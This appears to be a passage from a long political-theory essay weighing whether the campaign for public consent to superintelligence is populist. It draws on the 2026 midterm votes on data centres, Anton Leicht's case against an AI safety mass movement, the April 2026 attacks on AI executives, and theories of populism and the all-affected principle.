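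Governors noticed the public anger. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both courted data centres, but by August Abbott was telling regulators to hold up projects until residents were protected from higher bills. Shapiro stopped giving projects priority for permits unless developers met conditions including a local outreach campaign (Levy, 2026, *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*). Abbott's Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, ran an advertisement accusing him of "selling you out" to data-centre executives.

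Several winning candidates went further and proposed a local form of consent. Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that Hinojosa said she would block a permit if residents hadn't had a say, and that David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, was considering a rule requiring community support before a project goes ahead. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to "empower local communities to decide whether they want a data center in their town" (Tom's Guide, *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election winners*, 2026).

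The local version settles how the public would give consent, which FLI's texts leave open, because a town has a list of voters, a date for the ballot and a rule that the majority wins. It also attracts people who dislike the national demand. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) defends data centres and opposes a national ban on them, but accepts that local communities should decide, even when they reject one.

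Local refusal is harder to apply to superintelligence. A town that refuses a data centre keeps its water even if the developer builds elsewhere, but it couldn't avoid superintelligence if a company built it in another state. Sun's friends in the industry make a similar objection to data-centre moratoriums, saying they merely push construction abroad. She thinks they are probably right, but also that people without influence over AI will use "whatever leverage they can get".

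### What the midterms showed

Counts of the local data-centre votes in November differ, but in all of them the industry lost heavily. Ballotpedia counted 41 contests, of which the industry won one. The polling firm Redbud tracked 47 and reported that voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete. The later figure of 46 out of 47 probably adds the remaining two. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, and Cato points out that they ranged from bans to rules requiring approval. Some of these voters were therefore asking for a right to refuse data centres and had not yet refused any.

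How much AI affected the elections for Congress depends on which poll one reads.

| Poll | What voters rated or ranked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll | The importance of AI data centres to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| AP Voter Poll | The same | About 25% "crucial" |
| New York Times/Siena | A list of issues, including AI and data centres | 19th |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove their vote | 1% named AI |

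These results are compatible, because a voter who rates each issue separately can call five of them crucial but, if made to choose one, will probably choose the cost of living. Cygnal's founder, whom Mills quotes, called AI the "bottom option", which suggests that people were choosing from a list. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had reasons to claim a victory, but in its newsletter, *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results, since more voters cited corruption, living costs and the war in Iran.

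Other evidence of an effect is weaker than it looks. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of accelerating AI. But Republicans in general leaned that way, at least on data centres, so the figure means little without the same count for Republicans who kept their seats. Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two AI Populist spending groups lost, but warns that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The best evidence comes from the August survey, in which opponents of data centres were more likely to vote Democratic even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But Democrats had run against data centres all year, and some of their supporters may have adopted the party's position.

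*A generative election*, by the critic Brian Merchant (2026), described the public after the vote as "angry, and united". That is nearly true of opinion on local data centres, but CBS News reported that most Republicans who opposed a data centre near them still voted for Republican candidates.

The anger may also make the demand for consent more partisan. Democrats "frequently name-checked" Big Tech as a villain in the Senate races they won in Ohio and South Carolina, according to *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues). *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, co-sponsor of the superintelligence ban, responded to the results by urging the new Democratic majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". FLI had spent a year collecting signatures from both sides. Newsweek's ratings suggest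 this was sensible, because the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress were close on AI safety and far apart on data centres.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In September 2025, some weeks before FLI published its statement, the policy commentator Anton Leicht warned safety advocates not to try to build popular support (*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, 2025). He argued that the public already vaguely favoured AI regulation and experts were already credible, and that a badly built movement could damage both advantages.

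His first reason was that useful policies keep changing. Researchers are still learning which systems are dangerous and how governments could control them, but people who join a movement for a specific demand may see any change to it as a betrayal. A movement for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for rules on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would by then have been stuck with an unworkable policy. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, whereas nobody can see the risk of extinction going down.

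The year since has partly borne this out. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the threshold that Leicht considered obsolete, although the government would adjust it annually. But he also wrote that the safety movement had no goal as ambitious as Brexit, which had united people with very different reasons for wanting it. A ban on superintelligence is such a goal, and the demand has stayed the same since October 2025, even though its supporters disagree about when the ban should end.

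Leicht's second reason was that the movement could be captured. If it attracted people through fears about jobs, inequality or the environment, it could come to focus mainly on those subjects and turn into an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Politicians could then satisfy it with popular measures that did little for safety.

There is a good deal of evidence that wider anger at AI has changed the demand for consent. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* had 33 principles, while the statement made one demand, and FLI's Pro-Human Assembly brought together bereaved parents, Hollywood actors and people worried about extinction. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation, attributes the safety camp's electoral success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into concrete worries about jobs, children's safety and data centres. Campaigners seem to have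 made this change deliberately, so "bargain" may describe it better than "capture", but Leicht's objection to the result would be the same.

However, the easier causes haven't replaced the original one. Sanders warned the Assembly about catastrophe, and his bill would outlaw superintelligence. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own technology risks human extinction. The new Congress will be a better test. If it passes rules on data centres and chatbots but leaves the ban in committee, Leicht will have been largely right.

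His third reason was that opposition organised by funded groups could arouse suspicion. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht thought opposition that looked spontaneous, led on the populist right by Steve Bannon, had persuaded them. If funded safety groups had organised that opposition beforehand, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured, and officials would then have found it easier to dismiss genuine support too.

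Politicians have become suspicious of AI groups' spending on elections. Two rival AI camps, one of which wanted stricter safety rules, spent $27 million on a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) reports that when Micah Lasher won it in June 2026, he told both that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". The Assembly would also be poor evidence of spontaneous support, since FLI organised it and fewer than 300 people came.

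But the suspicion has not spread to ordinary voters the way Leicht feared. Abbott and Crowley hardened their positions during the campaign because opponents and residents pressed them, and nobody could plausibly say that a rich foundation invented the Texan ranchers' complaints. Their anger helps the campaigners less than they might wish, because the ranchers were complaining about water rather than superintelligence.

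### The cost of working behind the scenes

Transformer responded to Leicht in April 2026 by arguing that safety researchers' quiet approach had already failed. For years, they had dealt mainly with executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. This "created a vacuum", which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals filled. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress would pass AI legislation either way, and that the organised groups that turned up would shape it.

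McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a single disease, in which unaccountable billionaires gather too much power. He doesn't think voters' everyday worries about these things compete with the fear of extinction. This view makes a coalition easier to form, much as Laclau described separate demands joining against a common opponent. It also changes the argument, because if the problem is unaccountable billionaires, a safe superintelligence under public control would solve it. Someone who fears losing control of the machine itself could not accept that solution.

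Leicht conceded to Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution. He proposed narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse images. Such groups can get particular laws passed, but it is hard to see how they could show that the public as a whole had agreed to superintelligence, so anyone who takes the demand for consent seriously has to talk to the public at some point.

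Events may have done more than either strategy to draw attention to the subject. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* linked its new visibility in Washington in May 2026 to the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. Ynet adds the breach of Hugging Face and the widely shared resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

### The attacks in April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours they had also arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, on suspicion of shooting at the house. They released both pending investigation, and the pair reportedly had no connection with the first man. Nobody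 was hurt in either incident.

The week before, Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a data centre in his district, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note at his door reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

Little is certain about motive. The note left for Gibson concerns data centres and doesn't mention superintelligence. Neither Sun nor Transformer gives a motive for the two people released. The 20-year-old had written online about the risk of extinction, which fits the accusation against him but doesn't prove it. Sun says she doesn't know his motive.

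He had also reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Other safety advocates, including some of Altman's harshest critics, also condemned the attack. Those who cheered it were mostly Instagram and Reddit users with no visible link to the campaigns.

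In one post the accused man called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" and told readers that "These people are almost nothing like you". This is a purer form of moral antagonism than anything in FLI's two texts, but it is poor evidence of what the campaigners think. Anyone could join the forum, and PauseAI neither wrote nor adopted the post. Reporters quoted it because police had arrested its writer, so it isn't a fair sample of what members say. A movement with thousands of supporters will include a few who hate its opponents, as will the other side. Classifying the movement requires looking at what its organisations publish and what their leaders say repeatedly.

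By that standard, a remark by John Sherman counts for more. Soon after the Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, clips surfaced of a podcast in which he said people should respond to the AI race by marching on the laboratories and setting fire to them. The centre parted ways with him little more than two weeks after his hiring. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want the laboratories shut. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, and Transformer still describes some of his language as hyperbolic.

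## Does calling the demand populist count against it?

A critic who calls the consent demand populist could be warning that the campaign is bad for democracy, perhaps with remarks like John Sherman's in mind. The critic could also mean that banning superintelligence is unwise, or that supporters of a ban are an angry crowd whom nobody needs to answer. The academic definitions of populism support only the warning about democracy, and only when campaigners are anti-pluralist, meaning they treat themselves as the sole voice of the real people.

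### One word, different accusations

Populists are sometimes right about policy. If a leader who claimed to embody the nation demanded seat belts in every car, he would still be a populist, and seat belts would still save lives. Jan-Werner Müller, who thinks populism is dangerous, separates the question of whether someone is a populist from whether their views are right. In BBVA OpenMind's *The Rise and Rise of Populism*, he points out that Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, copied Geert Wilders's way of talking about immigrants but didn't become a populist, because Rutte never claimed to be the only representative of the real Dutch people. Müller objected to what Rutte said on other grounds. Similarly, calling the demand for a ban on superintelligence populist doesn't show that a ban would prevent too many medical discoveries. Someone who thinks it would needs an argument about medicine.

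Riker's sense of "populist" is a partial exception, because if his argument holds, a demand that depends on a single popular will is mistaken. But campaigners can ask for majority approval without assuming that such a will exists.

Calling the campaign populist is no better as a reason to ignore its supporters. In SSRC's *The Wrong Way to Think about Populism*, Müller criticises politicians and journalists for swinging between dismissing everything populists say and treating populists as the only people who know what worries the public. He also warns against assuming that everyone who votes for a populist party shares its leader's view of the opposition, since a French voter might simply like the party's farm policy. Steve Bannon's signature on the 2025 statement is therefore weak evidence about the views of the Nobel laureates who also signed it.

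The accusation about democracy is different, because anti-pluralism does damage even when the policy is good. A movement that claims it alone speaks for the people has to blame its defeats on someone else. After Norbert Hofer lost the Austrian presidential election of 2016, he said the winner had been "counted correctly, but not elected". In the same year, Viktor Orbán held a referendum on whether the European Union could settle refugees in Hungary without the Hungarian parliament's consent. Of those who voted, 98% gave the answer he wanted, but too few people took part for the result to be valid. According to Müller, the government treated those who stayed home as a silent majority on its side.

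Max Tegmark's "95%" claim has a mild form of this fault. But he exaggerated a majority that the poll had found, whereas Orbán invented consent after too few people had voted.

Opposition to elites does no such damage by itself. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *The Trump Era*, Müller notes that any civics textbook tells citizens to be vigilant towards the powerful, and he objects to dismissing that vigilance as populism. Mudde also considers populists anti-pluralist, so a text that attacks AI companies but allows for honest disagreement isn't dangerous in either man's sense.

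### Is populism always bad for democracy?

Even if a campaign met the full definition, theorists would disagree about how much that mattered. Apart from Müller's, the most developed case that populism harms democracy is the political theorist Nadia Urbinati's, in *Me the People* (2019) and later articles. Her *The Populist Substantialization of Popular Sovereignty* (2021) starts from the gap between voters and the politicians they elect. Representatives never simply reproduce their voters' wishes, and many neglect them. But she thinks democracy needs the gap, because citizens can watch, criticise and replace a representative only if he is someone other than themselves.

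Populist leaders promise to close the gap by embodying the people. Once a leader has persuaded his followers that he is the people, criticism of him sounds like an attack on them, and he has little reason to tolerate an opposition or a court. Urbinati grants that populists often describe the failings of representative government accurately, but she thinks their remedy is worse than those failings. In *Political Theory of Populism* (2019), she adds that the people such a leader celebrates are only one part of the people, set against another.

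The campaigners also complain that those who decide don't answer to the public, but they haven't proposed a leader to embody the public. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026) that populist leaders and large technology firms both tend to see regulators, courts and international bodies as obstacles to speed. A requirement for scientific agreement and public buy-in would be another such obstacle.

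The British political theorist Margaret Canovan was much more sympathetic to populism. In *Trust the People! Populism and the Two Faces of Democracy* (1999), she objected to colleagues who treated it as a disease. She thought democracy has a pragmatic face and a redemptive one. Pragmatically, democracy is a way of settling conflicts without violence, through elections, parties, lobbying and compromise. Its redemptive face is the promise that ordinary people will decide their own future.

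Canovan argued that democracy's two faces, practical deal-making and the promise of rule by the people, cannot survive without each other. Voters who see only deal-making in politics stop regarding the system as legitimate, while the popular will needs institutions to have any lasting effect. But institutions such as tax offices and parliaments never feel much like the voice of the people. When ordinary politics falls too far short of the promise, populists offer to keep it. She therefore called populism a shadow cast by democracy.

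The consent demand fits Canovan's account of the promise well, because companies are making a decision that could change everyone's life and voters have had almost no part in it. Her account also suggests how the demand could go wrong. Elected governments often have less power than voters suppose, as American farmers found in the 1890s, and voters' disappointment feeds the next populist movement. If Americans voted against superintelligence and a foreign company built it anyway, a government that had promised them control would seem to have betrayed them. To avoid this, campaigners have to say plainly that no single country can deliver what they are asking for.

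Ernesto Laclau and the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe went further and defended populism as a political strategy. In *For a Left Populism* (2018), Mouffe argued that the main parties of the left and right had accepted much the same economic policies since the 1980s, so elections no longer offered a real choice. She wanted the left to unite the demands of workers, immigrants, feminists and others against a common opponent, which she called the oligarchy. She thought such a movement could revive democracy if it worked through elections and treated the oligarchy as an adversary to defeat rather than an enemy to destroy.

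The worry is that people who have learned to see politics as "us" against "the oligarchy" may not observe that distinction. Urbinati contrasts representative democracy, in which a party stands for the whole, with populism, in which one part of the people governs for itself. *Universality, factionalism and exclusion*, a Spanish article, compares her view with Laclau and Mouffe's and argues in reply that populists exclude people in ways other democratic movements do too. This is partly true, since every party has opponents. But telling opponents that they have lost is different from telling them that they don't belong, and Mouffe depends on her readers doing only the first.

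In a 2012 collection subtitled *Threat or Corrective for Democracy?*, Cas Mudde and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser argued that populism can be either. It can bring people whom the main parties have ignored into politics and force politicians to respond to them, but it can also turn majority support into a reason to override courts and minorities. They expected it to do more good in opposition and more harm in government, particularly where democratic institutions are young.

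Jane Mansbridge and Stephen Macedo reached a similar conclusion from a thinner definition. In *Populism and Democratic Theory* (2019), they say that all populists share only the idea of the people in a moral battle against elites. Populists often also believe that the people are all alike, follow a single leader, are hostile to vulnerable minorities and are impatient with debate. Mansbridge and Macedo think the shared idea can be good for democracy and that the danger usually comes from these other traits. Their definition fits the American People's Party and the Spanish party Podemos, neither of which had many of the more dangerous traits.

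Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. Müller defines populism as exclusionary, which makes it harmful by definition, while Mansbridge and Macedo leave exclusion out of their definition and can count some populists as good. Someone who learns that a campaign is populist in Mansbridge and Macedo's sense still has to ask whether it excludes anybody. There is also a substantive disagreement about whether moral anger at an elite tends to turn into exclusion over time. Müller rejects the idea that populism is a useful corrective, partly because he thinks other parties can raise neglected complaints without claiming that they alone represent the people.

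### Anti-populism

Other critics think the label causes more trouble than the thing it describes. The Guardian (2019) reported a growing suspicion that populism was a bogeyman, no more real than the witches of Salem. The columnist Roger Cohen had already proposed giving up the word.

Scholars of anti-populism study people who use "populist" as an accusation. The Greek political theorist Yannis Stavrakakis traces the word's bad reputation to 1950s American critics of the People's Party, especially the historian Richard Hofstadter, and argues that European politicians and journalists inherited that reputation without noticing that it was disputed. During the Greek debt crisis, commentators applied the word to almost anyone who opposed spending cuts. Many of those opponents made an economic argument, which a critic could avoid answering by calling it populist.

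The American writer Thomas Frank makes a similar case in *The People, No* (2020). He describes how newspapers and businessmen in 1896 portrayed the Populists and William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate they supported, as ignorant and half mad. Some of the policies those critics mocked, including a graduated income tax and the direct election of senators, became law within two decades. The episode shows that respectable people can wrongly dismiss an unfamiliar demand as stupid. It doesn't show that every despised movement is right, since the Populists also wanted to coin silver freely, which many economists still think would have been a mistake.

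Anti-populists can also repeat the faults they criticise. Someone who says that all decent, educated people reject the demand for consent divides society into good and bad camps and places himself in the good one. Mudde calls this elitism.

The demand for a ban on superintelligence is easily called populist because the subject is technical and some supporters couldn't explain how a language model works. But most people can't explain how a nuclear reactor works either, and few would say that this disqualifies them from opposing one near their home. A critic who calls the demand populist because the public doesn't understand AI is objecting to the public's competence, and it would be clearer to say so.

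The scholars of anti-populism can overstate their case too. If every use of the label were an attempt to silence people, nobody could fairly use it against Orbán. Müller himself complained to an audience at the Carnegie Council of an "inflationary use" of the word, and his remedy is to use it more precisely. It is reasonable to ask anyone who calls the consent demand populist to name the passage in which campaigners claim that they alone represent the people, or else to make some other objection.

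### Should everyone at risk have a say?

The demand for consent could still be populist if it could be justified only by assuming a pure people or a single popular will, but an older argument for it assumes neither. Many democratic theorists accept some version of the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. For example, most people would think it unfair if a factory owner and the mayor decided alone to pipe waste into a river that a whole town drinks from.

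Applied to superintelligence, the argument runs as follows.

1. People should have a say in decisions that could gravely affect them.
2. Building superintelligence could gravely affect everybody.
3. At present a few companies are making that decision.
4. So those companies should not go ahead until everybody else has had a say.

The second step is the one accelerationists dispute, but it doesn't require certainty that superintelligence would be disastrous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that begins from the two conditions in the 2025 statement, reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Someone who put it at 1% could still accept the step. If a chemist wanted to run an experiment in her garage with a 1% chance of blowing up the street, her neighbours would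 expect her to ask their permission first.

The argument doesn't depend on the chemist's character, so it would apply even to a company run entirely by good people. Her neighbours need to agree only that she should ask them, and some might say yes. The argument is therefore compatible with pluralism.

The fourth step is the weak one, because having a say in a decision doesn't mean having a veto over it. A ban can also gravely affect people. If superintelligence would cure cancer, patients have an interest in its being built, so the all-affected principle gives them a say too. The principle supports a public decision but doesn't settle what should happen in the meantime. Under the 2025 statement, nobody could build superintelligence until the public had decided, which favours the cautious.

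Campaigners need a further reason for that default, and they have two fairly good ones. First, a society that waits can change its mind later, but one that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence probably can't. Second, in ordinary thinking about consent, a doctor needs permission to operate on a patient but not to leave the patient alone, and she may not experiment on one person without permission in order to cure another. Accelerationists can answer that waiting is irreversible for everyone who dies of a curable disease in the meantime. Those deaths are a serious loss, though nobody would have imposed a new danger on the people who died.

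### Foreigners and future people

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin noticed that the all-affected principle seems circular. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a dam, and farmers downstream will lose water only if the town builds it. If only the people affected by the actual decision may vote, nobody can tell whether the farmers should vote until the vote is over. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since almost any outcome might be on the agenda, he concluded that almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything.

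Many philosophers regard this conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, and that it can't draw boundaries between democracies, which is what people wanted the principle for. A worldwide vote on a French town's parking charges would be silly, because the charges would affect hardly any of the voters. But a machine that could outperform all humans would affect everyone, so the principle should produce a worldwide electorate for decisions about superintelligence.

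That is awkward for the campaigners, because their evidence of consent is mostly American. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If two-thirds of them approved of superintelligence in a fair referendum, fewer than 3% of the people at risk would have said yes. People elsewhere might well answer differently, as Lundgren and Tallberg's results for India and China suggest.

Goodin suggested that when a worldwide vote is impossible, a country could limit itself to decisions whose effects stay within its borders, or compensate the outsiders it harms. Neither would help here, because a country can't keep the effects of superintelligence at home, and if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate. The remaining option is an agreement between governments, which the draft treaty proposes. But some governments that would have to sign, including China's, don't hold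 free elections, so their signatures would be weak evidence that their people agreed.

Future people are harder to include because they can't vote, and the decision partly determines which of them will exist. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö discusses this problem in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*. A few countries have tried appointing someone to speak for them, and Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can advise ministers and criticize them publicly but has no vote, and nobody knows what people born in 2150 would say about superintelligence, which might prevent their births or cure their diseases.

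Tännsjö also describes a dispute about how much say each person should have. Some theorists want everyone affected to have an equal chance of taking part. Others think influence should be proportional to what each person has at stake, which better fits the idea that voting adds up interests. A child would lose more years to extinction than a pensioner would, and a cure for heart disease would probably help the pensioner sooner. Proportional votes would therefore lead to lasting arguments about who had the most to lose. Equal votes avoid this and are easier to defend when everyone's life is at stake.

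All these objections count against treating an American vote as the consent of humanity. They are weaker against the campaigners' basic complaint, because foreigners and future people have no more say in a board meeting at OpenAI than in an American election. A national vote would leave out most of the people at risk, but it would still include far more of them than the present arrangement does.

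### Could everyone ever consent?

Consent in medicine is individual, so a surgeon can't operate on a patient just because her neighbours voted for it. If consent to superintelligence worked the same way, a single refusal would stop it, and somebody would certainly refuse. Even if 99.9% of the world agreed, about 8 million people would still not have consented. The demand for consent would then amount to a permanent ban.

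Almost no public policy could pass a test that required the consent of every person it puts at risk. Coal-fired power stations, air travel and vaccination campaigns all impose some risk on people who never agreed to it, and governments allow them because the risk is small or the benefits are widely shared. A campaigner who applied this test only to AI would have to explain why.

People generally accept that a majority can expose a minority to slightly dirtier air, but most would not accept that a majority could expose a minority to a one in ten chance of death, partly because the risk is so much larger. The campaigners have usually avoided this problem by asking for "buy-in" or "support", neither of which requires everyone to agree. This makes their demand achievable, but it also makes it closer to a vote than to consent in the medical sense, because people who refused would still be subject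 to the result.

### Who gave them the right to decide?

Someone could also argue for public consent on the grounds of who has legitimate authority to decide, without relying much on the danger of superintelligence. The American philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for concluding that a person should be in charge because she knows more. My doctor may know that I should stop drinking, but this doesn't entitle her to take away my alcohol. Similarly, AI researchers may know far more about superintelligence than anyone else, and may even be right that it would be good for us, without having the right to decide for us.

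In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies this and several other theories of authority to an imaginary superintelligence with a limited role in government. One is Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree whenever somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. On this view, even a kind superintelligence would leave people unfree if they couldn't effectively challenge it. Rost finds that the arrangement fails at least four of six standards, and he thinks no redesign would fix two of those failures without new political theory. He admits that critics may find the result predetermined, because he took the standards from theories that assume humans govern one another.

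Rost writes about a machine that governs, but a company could build a superintelligence without putting it in charge of anything. The campaigners' conclusion follows only if superintelligence would give its owner, or itself, power over everyone, whether or not anyone granted that power. Many people who expect superintelligence believe this, but it is a prediction.

Without that prediction, the argument from authority is fairly weak. Nobody voted on the car, the smartphone or the internet, though all three changed how people live. Henry Ford didn't need the public's permission because he was selling a product, and legislators could later pass speed limits. If superintelligence were a product like this, the ordinary rules of commerce would presumably be enough. The campaigners' case is stronger if superintelligence would escape later control. Urbinati observes that democratic decisions are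 inherently temporary, and that people who lose a vote can accept it partly because they can try again. They couldn't try again after an irreversible decision, so there is more reason to involve the public beforehand.

The argument also leaves open how the public should be involved. Democracies hand large decisions to unelected central bankers and judges, and people mostly accept this because a legislature set up the institutions and can change them. An act of Congress licensing a superintelligence project might satisfy Estlund's objection without a referendum.

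### The case against asking the public

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, gives five objections to the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He thinks the idea rests on weak grounds, because many uses of AI don't need the kind of legitimacy that a government's use of force does. Wider participation, he argues, would also duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would take time and money, which some people have much more of than others. The participants could overlook moral problems or create new ones. Finally, he thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather make existing regulatory agencies more democratic.

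Himmelreich wrote before ChatGPT existed, about systems such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, not about superintelligence. Involving the public in the design of thousands of such systems would be exhausting, but a single decision on whether to build superintelligence would take much less of people's time and effort. His first objection is also weaker here, because a company that endangered everyone would be imposing a risk on them rather than offering a service.

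Of his points, the one about duplication applies best to superintelligence. If Congress can already ban or license superintelligence, it isn't clear what separate public consent would add. Sanders and Casar's bill is consistent with this view, since it relies on Congress and a new department. The campaigners' best reply is Sanders's complaint about lobbying, but if he is right, that is also a reason to reform Congress.

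Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they think seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They claim that people have been too quick to dismiss democratising AI, not that it has no drawbacks.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "democratise". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separate four meanings that AI companies mix up: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider share of its profits, and public influence over how it is governed. These can conflict, since a public with real influence might vote to restrict access, for example to a drug-discovery tool that only a few researchers need and that someone else could use to look for poisons. Andreessen's idea that people consent to AI by buying it concerns use, while the demand for public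 consent concerns governance. Seger and colleagues add that democratisation isn't good in itself.

A more basic objection is that voters don't know enough. The philosopher Jason Brennan has argued that uninformed voters impose bad decisions on everyone, and few ballot subjects would be less familiar than superintelligence. The standard reply comes from Robert Dahl, who doubted that any group could be both wise and trustworthy enough to rule in the public's place. AI companies are a poor choice because they would profit from public approval. Independent scientists are a better one, but how much risk is worth taking isn't a scientific question.

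Restraint also has drawbacks, some of which the draft treaty's supporters concede. Stopping superintelligence, possibly for decades, would mean giving up useful technology. It would also require enough monitoring to create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think that risk is smaller than on the present course. An American who fears China would add that a country that waited for its voters' consent might lose to one that didn't. Requiring public consent in only one country does little to answer that objection.

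Very little of the case against asking the public concerns populism. Himmelreich's worry that participants might overlook moral problems comes closest, along with the older liberal fear that majorities oppress minorities. The objections about duplication, cost, ignorance and foreign competition would be just as strong if campaigners never attacked AI executives or invoked "the people".

The fear of majorities can also count against building superintelligence. Suppose 70% of the public voted for it while scientists were still divided over whether it would kill everyone. The other 30% could fairly say that nobody has the right to gamble with their lives, whatever the margin. Someone convinced that superintelligence would be fatal has little reason to want a vote, because no majority could make it safe. That person should prefer an outright ban, or at least insist on the statement's other condition.
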